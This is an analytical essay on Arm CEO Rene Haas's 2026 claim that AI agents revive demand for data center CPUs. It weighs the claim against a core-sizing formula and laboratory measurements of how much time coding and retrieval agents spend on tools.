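# Rene Haas's argument that agentic AI revives demand for data center CPUs

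## What Haas said and what the claim requires

Arm, a British company that designs processors, licensed its designs to other firms for about 35 years and sold no chips of its own. On 24 March 2026, at an event in San Francisco, its chief executive, Rene Haas, announced the first chip it will sell, a data center processor called the AGI CPU. According to Arm's transcript of the keynote, Haas said that at some point "people kind of thought CPUs were dead" because AI seemed to need only specialized chips. He said AI agents had changed that and "you need more and more CPUs."

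A CPU, or central processing unit, is a general-purpose processor that runs operating systems, databases and most other programs, and coordinates the other chips in a computer. A server CPU has dozens or hundreds of cores, each of which can run a program independently. An accelerator is a chip specialized for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token takes billions of multiplications, most of which can run side by side, and an accelerator does thousands of them at once. Ordinary software has many steps that depend on the previous step, such as opening a file only if it exists, so it would leave most of an accelerator's hardware idle.

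A chatbot takes in a question and generates tokens for a person to read. An agent runs the same sort of model in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A chatbot asked why a program crashes will suggest some causes, while an agent may open the files, run the program, change a line and run the tests, repeating these steps a dozen times. Each of these actions is a tool call, and nearly all of them run on a CPU somewhere.

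Haas described three stages of computing demand. Before AI, a person typed a query (his example was seats left for a Warriors basketball game) and CPUs in the cloud did all the work. With chatbots, the cloud passes the request to an AI data center, where accelerators generate tokens and a CPU manages the traffic and sends the answer back. Agents put far more load on the same path because they issue requests faster than people can and run around the clock. Haas put the rise in tokens per human at fifteenfold or more. He compared the tokens to dirt that accelerators deliver by the dump truck, and CPUs to the machines that move it. Arm's *CEO Keynote*, the slide deck for the talk, illustrates a shortage of CPUs with a diagram of 28 requests in a queue and two GPUs marked as waiting. Arm disclosed no measurement behind the diagram.

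This account is weaker on moving tokens than on the work they trigger. A token of English text is about four characters, so an accelerator that generates 10,000 tokens a second puts out some 40 kilobytes, which a home internet connection could easily carry. CPUs do have work to do for each token, in scheduling requests and feeding the accelerators, but fifteen times as much text would hardly overload a data center by itself. Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who joined Haas on stage, was more specific about the work that tokens trigger, saying that an agent uses tools inside containers (isolated environments for running software) and runs Python scripts, which are jobs for CPUs. A ten-token command can start a software build that keeps 32 cores busy for minutes.

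### Why CPUs seemed secondary

Haas told the analyst Ben Thompson, in *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, about having to explain to investors and journalists why AI needed a CPU at all. He remembered them asking, "Can't the GPU run by itself?" SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reinvents the CPU for the age of agentic AI* (2026) also describes a time when people saw little role for general-purpose processors in AI.

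Investors had reasons not to be excited about CPUs. Accelerators do almost all the arithmetic in both training a model and answering chat questions. The CPU in the same server, the head node, loads data, starts jobs and handles the network. Once it is fast enough to keep the accelerators busy, a faster one brings the owner little benefit. TechSpot notes that Nvidia sold its earlier Grace CPUs mainly as companions to GPUs. The CPU market also grew slowly. AMD (2026), which sells both kinds of chip, told a conference in June that the general-purpose CPU market used to grow at single-digit rates. Haas said that six months before Nvidia announced a CPU to sell separately, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was "essentially not thinking he had a CPU business".

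Still, AI data centers never stopped using CPUs. Arm estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center already held about 30 million CPU cores before agents arrived. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) converts that into roughly 300,000 CPU chips, alongside 500,000 or 600,000 accelerators. Calling the CPU "dead" therefore exaggerates the belief that AI spending and growth would go to accelerators while CPUs played a supporting role.

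### The chip and the people selling it

The AGI CPU has up to 136 cores and a rated power of 300 watts, according to the press release from Arm (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometer process, as two pieces of silicon that work as one chip. Meta is the lead partner and helped to develop it, and customers include OpenAI, Cloudflare, SAP and SK Telecom. Reuters' *Arm unveils new AI chip, expects it to add billions* (2026) reported that some customers had samples at the launch and that Arm planned volume production for the second half of 2026. "AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence. In the press session that Arm (2026) transcribed, a journalist asked whether the term was more than a name, and Haas talked about branding, AI everywhere and CPUs as "table stakes".

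The project began for reasons other than agents. Customer demand had led Arm toward selling chips "even before the agentic stuff took off", Haas said in Arm's transcript of that day's investor questions. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, told the keynote audience that Meta had surveyed the market at least two years earlier and found no CPU that met its targets for both performance and power. Meta's order therefore shows that a very large buyer wanted an efficient server CPU, but it is weak evidence that agents created the need.

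Arm gains if Haas is right, because it collects royalties on the chips its licensees sell and now has its own chip, from which it expects billions of dollars a year. Haas acknowledged a bias when he compared Arm with its rivals in the interview with Thompson, saying "do I have a biased opinion? Of course."

AMD and Nvidia, which also sell CPUs, made similar claims that month, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported their claims alongside Haas's. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in early March that CPU demand had far exceeded her expectations, and Wccftech quotes her as saying that customers thought the demand for CPUs alongside AI "was perhaps something that was under-forecasted". On 16 March Nvidia launched Vera, which NVIDIA (2026) calls the first processor "purpose-built" for agentic AI and reinforcement learning. Because all three companies sell CPUs, their agreement is not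 independent evidence that demand is rising. Su's remark deserves a little more weight than a slogan because it admits a forecasting mistake and can be checked against AMD's later sales. Weil and Janardhan are buyers, so they have less reason to exaggerate demand, but they were also guests at a supplier's launch, and neither gave a figure for the CPU work an agent creates.

### Four claims in one

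"More and more CPUs" is at least four claims:

1. Agents create more CPU work per task than chatbots do.
2. That work requires more CPU cores per accelerator.
3. Data center operators therefore buy more CPUs.
4. A good part of those CPUs will be Arm designs.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, but Haas went from one to the next without a pause, and most coverage did the same.

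CPU work per task is best measured in core-seconds, where one core-second is one core kept busy for one second. Elapsed time can mislead because it includes waiting. An agent that waits 40 seconds for a slow website uses almost no CPU, while one that keeps 16 cores busy compiling code for 40 seconds uses 640 core-seconds. A chart of elapsed time would show both as 40 seconds of tool use. Agents that write and test software very likely use more core-seconds than a chat answer does, but for an agent that mostly searches and reads, the increase could be small. Tool work that runs on a programmer's own laptop or another company's search engine also falls outside the AI data center.

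**Cores per accelerator.** Agents also use more accelerator time, and Haas's fifteenfold rise in tokens is first of all a rise in accelerator work. In an invented example, a chat answer takes 2 core-seconds and 10 accelerator-seconds, while an agent's task takes 30 and 150. CPU work per task rises fifteenfold, but the data center still needs one busy core for every five busy accelerators, only more of both. If the agent also runs long test suites, so that its task takes 120 core-seconds, the number of cores per accelerator rises fourfold. Haas's argument requires something like this second case, where CPU work grows faster than accelerator work.

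Haas told Thompson that each core may end up running its own agent, in which case the number of cores would rise with the number of agents. As a general rule, this seems to overstate the number of cores needed, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model's next tokens, and the core can serve other agents meanwhile. A better argument for his claim starts from a point Thompson made to him, that accelerators are probably the biggest cost in the data center. If a shortage of cores leaves accelerators idle even occasionally, an operator may do well to keep plenty of spare cores for the moments when many agents need one at once. The right number of cores would then depend on peak demand, and an estimate based on average CPU work would be too low.

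Even if the ratio has to rise, operators may not need to buy more CPUs. Arm expects the extra cores to go in head nodes, in racks of CPUs beside the accelerators, and in systems elsewhere in the data center that handle agents' traffic. An operator might meet some of that need without buying anything, by using idle cores in servers it already owns or by improving its software so that each tool call takes less work. It might also buy chips with more cores. Haas recalled that people once thought 64 cores might be enough for a server CPU; Amazon's Graviton5 has 192. A company that replaces each 64-core chip with a 192-core chip triples its cores without increasing its number of chips. Arm's forecast of a fourfold rise per gigawatt is also for cores rather than chips.

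Operators may also want CPUs that they cannot get or power. Haas himself called it a problem to fit the extra cores into data centers already "stuffed to the brim", and he told Thompson that Arm could sell more chips if more memory were available to go with them. A boom in sales would not prove that agents caused it either, because companies also buy CPUs to replace old servers and to run ordinary cloud software.

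Arm's designs reach data centers in other companies' chips and now in Arm's own AGI CPU, and success with one is little evidence of success with the other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have their own server CPUs based on licensed Arm designs, and Nvidia's Vera is also Arm-based. In Arm's press release, Amazon's James Hamilton says that Graviton, Amazon's Arm-based CPU, powered most of the computing capacity Amazon's cloud added in 2025. By September 2026 the research firm IDC put the market for servers with accelerators at $53.0 billion for Arm and $34.6 billion for x86, the rival architecture of Intel and AMD, according to GamesBeat's *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs*. Much of that lead comes from Nvidia, which pairs its GPUs with its own Arm CPUs. Buyers of separate CPU racks can choose more freely between the two architectures, and x86 still has most of the wider server market.

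Haas's case for Arm in that contest is performance per watt. The Next Platform calculates that the AGI CPU uses 2.2 watts per core, compared with 3.9 for a 128-core Intel Xeon and 2.3 for Intel's 144-core Sierra Forest. It strongly suspects that Arm's cores are a lot faster than Sierra Forest's, so Arm may well have an advantage over that chip, but it would have to come from the work each core does, since power per core is nearly the same. Software is a smaller obstacle than it was. Paul Saab of Meta said that five engineers moved Meta's code to Arm in about 90 days, although getting suitable machines into production took another two and a half years. Haas concedes that x86 remains strong in older software that companies run on their own premises.

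None of this guarantees buyers for the AGI CPU itself. At the investor session, Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan counted as many as seven other companies that sell or design Arm-based chips and suggested that together they already covered the whole market. Haas replied that the need for computing, especially power-efficient computing, was making the market much larger. He may be right, but he is assuming the growth in CPU demand that the rest of his argument has to prove.

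## Where an agent's work falls on the CPU

Whether agents need more CPU cores per accelerator depends on what those cores do during a task. Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to repair a program that misreads dates. The agent has read several files and changed a line, and is now about to run the program's tests. The model runs on accelerators in a data center. The tests run on another server in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine that isolates the agent's commands from the rest of that server. A step is one call to the model plus the tool calls that result from it.

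### One step of a coding agent

The step begins when the agent's software sends the model the whole transcript, including the developer's instructions, the files and the results of earlier commands. The head node's CPU receives this text and converts it into tokens. The accelerators cannot start on the request until tokenization finishes, but they may be processing other users' requests in the meantime.

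Accelerators avoid reprocessing most of the transcript by keeping a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for tokens already processed. Tokenizers usually start again from the beginning, because new text can change how the old text divides into tokens. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, give the example of a request that ends in "pipe" and a continuation that begins with "line", which form one token together but two if tokenized separately. A single wrong token changes the model's input and invalidates the rest of the cache. In their records of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, the median call added about 1,400 characters to a context of around 100,000 tokens. Tokenizing everything again took only 13.4 milliseconds of core time per request. If each GPU gets a request every two seconds, 1,000 GPUs need about seven CPU cores for this work. Tokenization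 can therefore delay an answer noticeably, but it creates little demand for CPUs.

Next, the head node's CPU picks the requests that the accelerators will process together and launches the small programs (kernels) that do the arithmetic. The accelerators now do nearly all the work, reading the new part of the transcript in one pass and then generating tokens one at a time. After each token, the CPU checks whether the output has ended and launches the next round. The CPU's jobs are small but urgent, because a large model often runs across eight GPUs that must keep exchanging results. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a one-millisecond delay in launching work on one GPU leaves the other seven waiting for that millisecond.

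While the model works, the sandbox server has nothing to do for the agent. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions of everyday work with Claude Code and Codex. The model's part of a step took 11.5 seconds on average, with a median of 4.9 seconds, and the median output was 214 tokens.

In the example, that output is a request to run the test suite, in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and arguments. The agent's software parses the request and passes the command to the sandbox. This step, called orchestration, takes little computing. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents whose model chooses each action from systems in which ordinary program code fixes the order. In both cases, the orchestration code mostly passes messages and waits. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*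 (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) leaves the orchestrator out of its analysis because it generally causes no noticeable bottleneck. Once the sandbox has the command, the accelerators do no work for this session until the test results come back.

If the sandbox is already running, the command starts almost at once. If not, the delay depends on what the server has stored. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a sandbox with three Python packages from an image (a packaged copy of its files) that the server had not yet downloaded. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages, work that uses the network and the disk as well as the CPU. Restoring sandboxes from snapshots, which are saved copies of a running sandbox's memory with a package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

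Then the tests run, which can give the CPU serious work. A test suite may load a large program, build parts of it and keep several cores busy, or it may finish in a tenth of a second. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code on 144 runs of software repair tasks and found short bursts that could use more than one core. Over a whole task, including time spent waiting for the model, an agent used an average of 13.2% of one core with one model and 7.6% with another. A core reserved for each agent, as Haas imagines, would have been idle about nine-tenths of the time.

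Finally, the software in the sandbox collects the tests' output, serializes it (converts it to a form that can be sent over a network) and sends it back. The agent's software adds the output to the transcript and makes a new request, and the head node tokenizes everything again. No person has to read or type anything in between. In the coding sessions that *CacheWise* (2026) examines, completed tool calls triggered 20 times as many model requests as users did, at the median.

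### Searching documents and storing the cache

Some tools search instead of running code. An agent that answers questions from a company's documents turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages with similar vectors. Raj and colleagues tested an exact version of this search over 115 gigabytes of documents, in which the CPU compares the question with every stored vector. Reading that much data strains memory as much as the cores. Accordingly, in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) class vector databases as limited by memory and sandboxes as limited by the CPU. The two also scale differently, since in the systems Choi and colleagues describe, all sessions share one retrieval container, while each coding request gets its own sandbox container.

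Haas told reporters that all the work agentic AI requires is "CPU-bound", according to Hertz (2026), in *Arm Releases First-Ever Silicon Product to Solve Agentic AI Challenges*. That goes too far even for the tools that agents use. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) compares 19 agent tools on a CPU and a GPU, and 11 ran more than five times faster on the GPU. Many of the 19 are themselves neural networks, such as speech recognizers, which are expected to run faster on a GPU. Vector search gained modestly, while document parsers, log analyzers and programs that call web services gained nothing. The last three are much closer to a coding agent's usual work.

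The KV cache stays in the accelerator's memory while the tests run, and it can be very large. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, needs about 330 kilobytes of cache per token. Zhu and colleagues found a median of about 119,000 cached tokens per step, which would take up 39 gigabytes with that model, or half the memory of an Nvidia H100 GPU. Newer models often store far less per token, but the operator still has to choose whether to leave a waiting session's cache in place, delete it and recompute it later, or copy it to host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the CPU. Over a 64-gigabyte-per-second link, the copy would take about 0.6 seconds. Dedicated hardware moves the bytes and the CPU only sets up the transfer, so copying caches gives operators a reason to buy more host memory and faster links, but little reason to buy more cores.

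### Head nodes, CPU racks and the control plane

Mohamed Awad, who runs Arm's cloud AI business, named three uses for the AGI CPU when a TechInsights analyst asked how a rack of CPUs would work with a rack of GPUs. According to Arm's transcript, the simplest is the head node, and Awad's examples were the accelerator makers Rebellions and Positron. In the date-parser example, the head node does the tokenizing, scheduling and launching. The number of head nodes rises with the number of accelerator servers, whether they serve agents or chatbots, though agents' long transcripts add some work to each head node.

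For agents, Awad described a dense rack of CPUs for choosing which model to call and sending jobs to tools, applications and databases. The sandbox and the document search would both run on this rack. Judging by Choi and colleagues' description, the tools would use most of the cores. Awad also said that customers want the rack right next to the accelerators so that messages arrive quickly. The distance hardly matters for most coding work, because a message crosses a data center in well under a millisecond and a step takes seconds. The sandboxes could just as well run on spare servers in another building. Agents that make many very short calls would benefit more from a nearby rack.

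The remaining use is what Awad called the data center's control plane, the services and network software that agents' traffic passes through. When an agent fetches a customer record, other machines check its permissions, route the request, query a database and log the access. Awad said this traffic is increasing CPU use, which is plausible, but the increase is hard to measure because the same services also handle requests from people and ordinary programs. At the investor session, Awad presented F5, which builds networking and security appliances, as a customer. According to Arm's transcript, he said F5 was interested because it could run one version of its software on both its cheap and its expensive products, a reason unrelated to agents.

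### Tokens and tool calls

Haas explained the growth to Thompson by saying that the more tokens accelerators generate, the more there is to distribute, orchestrate and schedule, and "that is a CPU task purely". Some of the head node's work rises with the number of tokens, because the CPU has to act after each one. But a single launch by the CPU serves every request the accelerators are processing together, so even this work can grow more slowly than the number of tokens.

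Tool work has no fixed relation to the number of tokens a model generates. A model might write 50 tokens of reasoning before it runs the tests, or 5,000, and the tests take the same number of core-seconds either way. Zheng and colleagues found that tasks with more rounds of conversation took longer, but the number of rounds was almost unrelated to peak memory (a correlation below 0.11). Memory use depended on the command, and running tests needed far more than checking which files had changed. These memory results are only indirect evidence about CPU time. In a more direct comparison by Choi and colleagues, a web-search agent averaged 13.9 rounds on one set of questions and a document-search agent averaged 3.0 on another. The web agent still put little load on the local CPU, because it spent so much of its time waiting for other companies' servers.

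Tokens and tool calls will often increase together because more people are using agents, but that alone need not change the number of cores per accelerator. Haas's later accounts put more weight on tool work. At the Computex trade show in June, he listed tool calls and workflows alongside managing tokens, according to Digital Today. Arm's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) drops the emphasis on tokens and attributes the load to code execution, retrieval, tool calls and large numbers of agents running at once. This list is better, but it doesn't include how much load each item adds.

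### How many cores an accelerator needs

A short formula gives the number of cores:

cores per accelerator = (B / L) × s / u

B is the number of model requests in progress on one accelerator, and L is the average number of seconds the model takes per step, so the accelerator completes B / L steps per second. For example, if 32 requests are in progress and each takes 8 seconds, 4 finish every second. Each step needs s core-seconds of CPU work, so multiplying B / L by s gives the average number of busy cores. The last term, u, is the target utilization, the fraction of the time the operator wants its cores to be busy. It has to be well below 1 because tool calls come in bursts and would queue if there were no spare cores.

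Suppose B = 32, L = 8, s = 4 and u = 0.5. Four steps a second at 4 core-seconds each keep 16 cores busy, so a target utilization of 50% requires 32 cores per accelerator. If a faster accelerator halves L to 4 seconds, the requirement doubles to 64 cores, although agents do no more work per step. This effect is a much better argument for Haas's claim than the distribution of tokens. Choi and colleagues observed the same mechanism when they varied the model's response time and found that faster responses made the tool runs of different sessions overlap more.

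The doubling requires enough sessions to keep the accelerator full. Each session alternates between the model and its tools, so the number of live sandboxes is (B / L) × (L + tool time). With 6 seconds of tool time per step, the slower accelerator supports 56 sandboxes and the faster one 80. An operator that buys the faster chip but gains no users still has 56 sessions. Those sessions complete 5.6 steps a second and need about 45 cores.

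The formula also shows that more tokens can reduce the need for cores. Suppose the model writes four times as many tokens before each tool call, and L rises to 32 seconds. The accelerator still produces the same number of tokens per second, but it finishes only one step a second, so 8 cores are enough.

All rows below use s = 4 and u = 0.5. The last row uses the average model and tool times that Zhu and colleagues recorded, but its other inputs are still invented.

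| Case | B | L (seconds) | Tool time (seconds) | Steps per second | Cores per accelerator | Live sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 32 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 32 | 56 |
| Model twice as fast, more sessions | 32 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 64 | 80 |
| Model twice as fast, same sessions | 22.4 | 4 | 6 | 5.6 | 45 | 56 |
| Four times the tokens per step | 32 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 38 |
| Average times from coding sessions | 32 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 22 | 79 |

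The times need to be averages because medians would be badly misleading. In those sessions, the median tool time per step was 0.1 seconds, while the average was 16.8 seconds. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time, and some of them were probably just waiting for the developer to answer a question.

Four core-seconds per step is a reasonable guess for ordinary coding. An average step in Zhu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 28 seconds, and Zheng and colleagues measured CPU use at 7.6% to 13.2% of a core, which together give between 2 and 4 core-seconds per step. This is only a rough check because the two studies covered different tasks. An agent that rebuilds a large program at every step could easily need 100 core-seconds per step, which would raise the starting example from 32 cores to 800.

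B is just as uncertain, and it could greatly reduce the number of cores needed. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140. The rest would hold the caches of only 12 or 13 sessions at 39 gigabytes each, or fewer than two per GPU. At that value, the starting example needs fewer than two cores instead of 32. A model with a more compact cache would fit many more sessions on each accelerator and so need more cores. Haas gave none of the four inputs, so "more and more CPUs" could mean almost any number.

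Live sandboxes need memory even when their cores are idle. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports lightweight sandboxes that use about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at their peak, so 512 of them fill only 5% of a large server's memory. The coding sandboxes Zheng and colleagues measured could reach 2 to 4 gigabytes. If an operator reserved that much for each, a machine with 128 gigabytes would hold 32 to 64 of them while using less than 36% of its CPU capacity. The operator would then be buying servers for their memory and leaving most of their CPU capacity unused.

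The formula's count of live sandboxes also leaves out the time when the user is reading or away. Chang and colleagues found production sessions that stayed open for minutes or hours between steps. Shutting each sandbox down after every tool call would free its memory, but saving and restoring the sandbox also costs money. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) examines a commercial platform where this approach cut the cost of the sandboxes by 65% but raised the customer's total bill to 4.9 times what it had been.

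### When idle accelerators justify spare cores

Accelerators cost so much more than CPU cores that even a little idle accelerator time can cost more than many extra cores. Suppose an accelerator costs $4 an hour and a core $0.02. If the accelerator spends 10% of its time waiting for CPU work, the operator loses $0.40 an hour, the price of 20 more cores. Actual cloud prices still support the argument, though less strongly. Chung and colleagues cite $55.04 an hour for a server with eight H100s and $0.03 to $0.06 for a vCPU, which on most Intel and AMD servers is one of a core's two threads. At $0.05 per vCPU, a tenth of one H100's hourly price would cover almost 14 vCPUs. They calculate that 16 extra vCPUs add about 1.5% to the server's price, so adding them breaks even if it recovers about 1.5% of the GPUs' time.

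The argument is strongest for the head node. Every session on the accelerators needs the head node's CPU, so a delay there holds them all up at once and leaves none to use the idle accelerators. Chung and colleagues conclude that fewer than 4 to 8 cores per GPU risks a measurable slowdown. Many servers already have that many, so an operator may only need to allocate enough of them to each job.

The argument often fails for tools. While the date parser's tests run, the accelerators can work on other people's requests. If enough of those requests are ready, a slow tool delays one developer but leaves no accelerator idle, so the $0.40 is not lost. Arm's slide shows requests piling up while two GPUs wait, which can therefore happen only if something keeps other sessions from using those GPUs.

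A general shortage of CPU cores would leave the accelerator partly idle. The starting example needs 16 busy cores to complete 4 steps a second. With only 12 cores, at most 3 steps a second can finish, and about a quarter of the accelerator's capacity goes unused. Adding sessions would only lengthen the queue for the CPUs. An accelerator can also be idle at times because traffic is light, because it is reserved for one customer with a handful of agents, or because a round of reinforcement learning may have to wait for its slowest sandbox.

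Accelerator memory is also limited, and *CacheWise* describes long coding sessions competing for it. While a session waits for its tests, its cache takes up space that an active session could use. If the operator deletes the cache, the accelerator has to reprocess much of the transcript when the results arrive. Faster tools would therefore save some accelerator time even on a busy system, though moving the cache to host memory might save the same time for less money.

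Where none of this applies, extra cores for tools still make agents finish sooner. Some customers will pay for that, but the operator must then weigh the cost of the cores against the value of a shorter wait, and the price of the accelerators is irrelevant to that decision.

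## Laboratory measurements of time spent on tools

The formula for cores per accelerator depends on the CPU work in each step of a task. Most laboratory studies instead report the latency share of tools, the share of a task's total elapsed time during which tools run, because it is easier to record. *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel, reported some of the highest shares, up to 90.6% on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU. The current version of the paper uses two other systems, one with a 64-core Intel Xeon CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and one with a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and an Nvidia H200, which runs the tested models considerably faster.

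They ran five workloads on each system. A question-answering program uses the exact document search described earlier and gives the best passages to a model. A web assistant searches the web, shortens the pages it finds and has a model answer from the shortened text. Toolformer is a model trained to call tools, in this case a calculator service for math problems. ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant, looks up scientific papers. SWE-Agent, a coding agent, writes programs and runs them.

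Document retrieval took 81% to 83% of the elapsed time on the Xeon system and up to 89% on the Grace system. Toolformer spent most of its time running the model, 88% on Xeon and 77% on Grace. The coding agent varied most between the systems, with its commands taking 25% to 38% of the time on Xeon and up to 65% on Grace.

### What a faster accelerator changes

Raj and colleagues conclude that faster accelerators shift the bottleneck to the CPU. With 128 coding tasks running at once, they found the H200 to be 2.8 times as fast as the RTX Pro 6000. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds on the RTX Pro 6000 system, with 62 seconds in the model and 38 in tools. The H200 would cut the model's time to 22 seconds, so the task would take 60 seconds and the tools' share would rise from 38% to 63%, close to the 65% they reported.

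The CPU does the same work for this task on both systems. But if enough other tasks are waiting to keep the faster GPU fully occupied, the sizing formula gives 2.8 times as many cores per GPU, which supports Haas's claim. The tools' share of latency rises only by a factor of 1.7, so it understates the effect.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the GPU, because the two systems also have different CPUs. When Raj and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128, the average command took 1.53 times as long on the Xeon and 1.94 times as long on the Grace. The tools' larger share of the time on the second system could therefore be partly due to a CPU that handles this work less well.

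Their throughput tests are better evidence that CPUs can hold a system back. With 128 web-assistant tasks running at once instead of 64, each system finished at most 5% more tasks per second. The coding agent gained 15% to 18%. Summarizing web pages took about twice as long because the tasks were competing for CPU cores, while the model's part took about the same time. The GPU could have done more work if the CPU had kept up. A batch test makes a CPU bottleneck more likely, since all 128 tasks start together and tend to reach their tools together. Real users' requests would be more spread out.

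### Choices that favor the CPU

Several choices in these experiments affect the results, and most of them make the CPU look more important.

The models that ran on the researchers' own GPUs had at most 32 billion parameters. A small model answers quickly, which raises both the share of latency that comes from tools and the number of CPU cores each GPU needs. Commercial services can make a much larger model equally fast by spreading it over several GPUs. Tools can therefore take as large a share of latency with a large model as with a small one, but the large model needs fewer cores per GPU. If it needs eight GPUs to complete as many steps per second as a small model does on one, each GPU needs an eighth as many cores.

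The choice of exact search matters even more, because an approximate search would check only a small part of the stored vectors, though it might miss a good passage. Raj and colleagues chose exact search because Quinn and colleagues had found that it made answers 14% to 53% more accurate, depending on the model and the number of passages. In the first version of Raj and colleagues' paper, which used a larger collection of documents, retrieval took 6 to 8 seconds per question and the model took less than half a second. An operator with that delay would have a strong reason to accept an approximate search, which would reduce both retrieval's share of the latency and the CPU work.

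The document program also searches for every question, because its code fixes the order of the steps. It is therefore not an agent in Haas's sense, although it spends the largest share of its time on tools of the five. Chang and colleagues compared such a program with one in which a model first decides whether to search. In their test, the model skipped the search for 90% of questions, and the language model became the slowest part.

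For the web assistant, Raj and colleagues chose a summarizer called LexRank, which runs on the CPU and picks out the sentences most similar to the rest of the text. A language model could do this job on the GPU, so the choice moves work from the GPU to the CPU. One of their reasons is out of date, because language models have improved greatly since 2020, when Maynez and colleagues, whom they cite, found invented details in 73% to 79% of the summaries that models wrote. The first version of the paper also cited the expense of GPU time. That reason is still good, and it supports Haas's case a little, because operators who want to save GPU time may move other work to CPUs too.

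Toolformer, ChemCrow and the web assistant all call other organizations' servers. In the first version, the calculator service took 1.4 to 1.7 seconds per problem, and ChemCrow's literature search took 4 to 10 seconds. Raj, Wang and Krishna counted this time as tool processing on CPUs, but much of it was probably spent waiting for replies, which increases the tools' share of latency without adding CPU work.

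Raj did the work as an intern at Intel, which sells server CPUs, and the paper has Intel co-authors. Intel's commercial interest could have encouraged them to choose workloads that use the CPU heavily. There is no sign that it affected the measurements themselves, and one of the two systems has an Nvidia CPU.

### Agents that spend most of their time in the model

Souvik Kundu, an Intel researcher who worked on the current version, also co-authored *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which found nearly the opposite. The study ran the coding agent Claude Code with open models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on two Nvidia H100s. Across five sets of tasks, tools took 2% to 29% of the elapsed time and the model took the rest. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of repairs and changes to large programs, tools took at most 17.7%.

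Model size cannot explain the difference, since these models are about as large as the largest that Raj and colleagues ran. The tasks probably explain more of it. The coding tests in the first version of Raj's paper were mostly short programming problems, where running the program is a large part of the job. An agent working on SWE-bench Pro has to read and edit a large codebase, and its context grew to an average of 69,000 to 80,000 tokens. It also makes many model calls between long-running commands.

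Even the 29% overstates the work that CPUs did. It comes from GAIA, a set of research questions on which the agents spent much of their tool time fetching web pages or waiting for subagents. A subagent is an agent that the main one starts to work on part of the task. Yuan and colleagues count its whole run as one tool call, although the run includes model calls. On GAIA, subagent runs averaged between 322 and 916 seconds in three of the configurations, and part of that was GPU time.

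The number of steps was a poor predictor of CPU work here too. On a set of data-analysis tasks, the larger model took 18 turns per task with its reasoning mode on and 109 with it off. Without reasoning, it attempted 2,757 file edits, retrying repeatedly as 95% of them failed. Each attempt required another model call, but editing a file takes very little CPU time.

Yuan and colleagues measured these shares with few enough agents that their KV caches fitted in GPU memory. When they raised the limit from 15 agents at once to 25 in a separate test, the caches no longer fitted, and text generation for each request slowed to about a third of its earlier speed. On a server short of GPU memory, the model would therefore take an even larger share of the time. The GPU would also finish fewer steps, so it would need fewer CPU cores.

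### Work outside the language model

Chang and colleagues tested a wider range of software than either group. They ran ten applications, including coding agents, web and desktop agents, and a program that writes research reports, and recorded 4,641 requests and 118,274 tool calls. In five of the ten, the other components together took more time than the language model, or about as much. For an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the desktop sandbox took over 70% of the time. The sandbox's work runs on the CPU, so this agent is a good example for Haas's argument.

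The highest share, 90%, belongs to an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. Its sandboxes contain GPUs for these experiments, so most of its time outside the language model is still spent on accelerators. The report-writing program is similar. Its largest part was often embedding, which turns documents into vectors using a neural network that normally runs best on an accelerator. A good deal of the work outside the language model therefore creates no demand for CPUs.

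The split between model time and tool time also varied by request, even with the same agent and model. When Claude Code answered questions about films or databases, the model took up to 90% of the time, but tools took up to 84% for requests that involved maps or Wikipedia. A single percentage for agents would therefore depend mostly on which requests the researchers included.

Chang and colleagues also varied the speed of the model, which tests Raj's inference more directly. In the report-writing program, they replaced a model that generates 51 tokens a second with one that generates 21, for both writing and summarizing. The language models' share of the time rose from 38% to 49%, overtaking embedding as the largest part. A faster model therefore increases the share of time spent on the rest of the system. But embedding time also rose, from about 4.5 hours to 6, so the two runs did not do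 exactly the same work.

Memory use varied far more than the latency shares did. The median sandbox tested peaked at about 0.8 gigabytes, while one session reached 28 gigabytes during compilation and testing. A server with 512 gigabytes could hold 640 sandboxes at the median peak but only 18 at 28 gigabytes each.

Chang and colleagues estimated costs from public cloud prices. For the machine-learning agent, sandboxes made up over 99% of the estimated cost, mostly because they included GPUs. Dedicated sandboxes also cost money while they wait for the language model, so even an agent whose sandboxes have no GPUs could have a large tool bill while doing little CPU work.

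### From elapsed time to core-seconds

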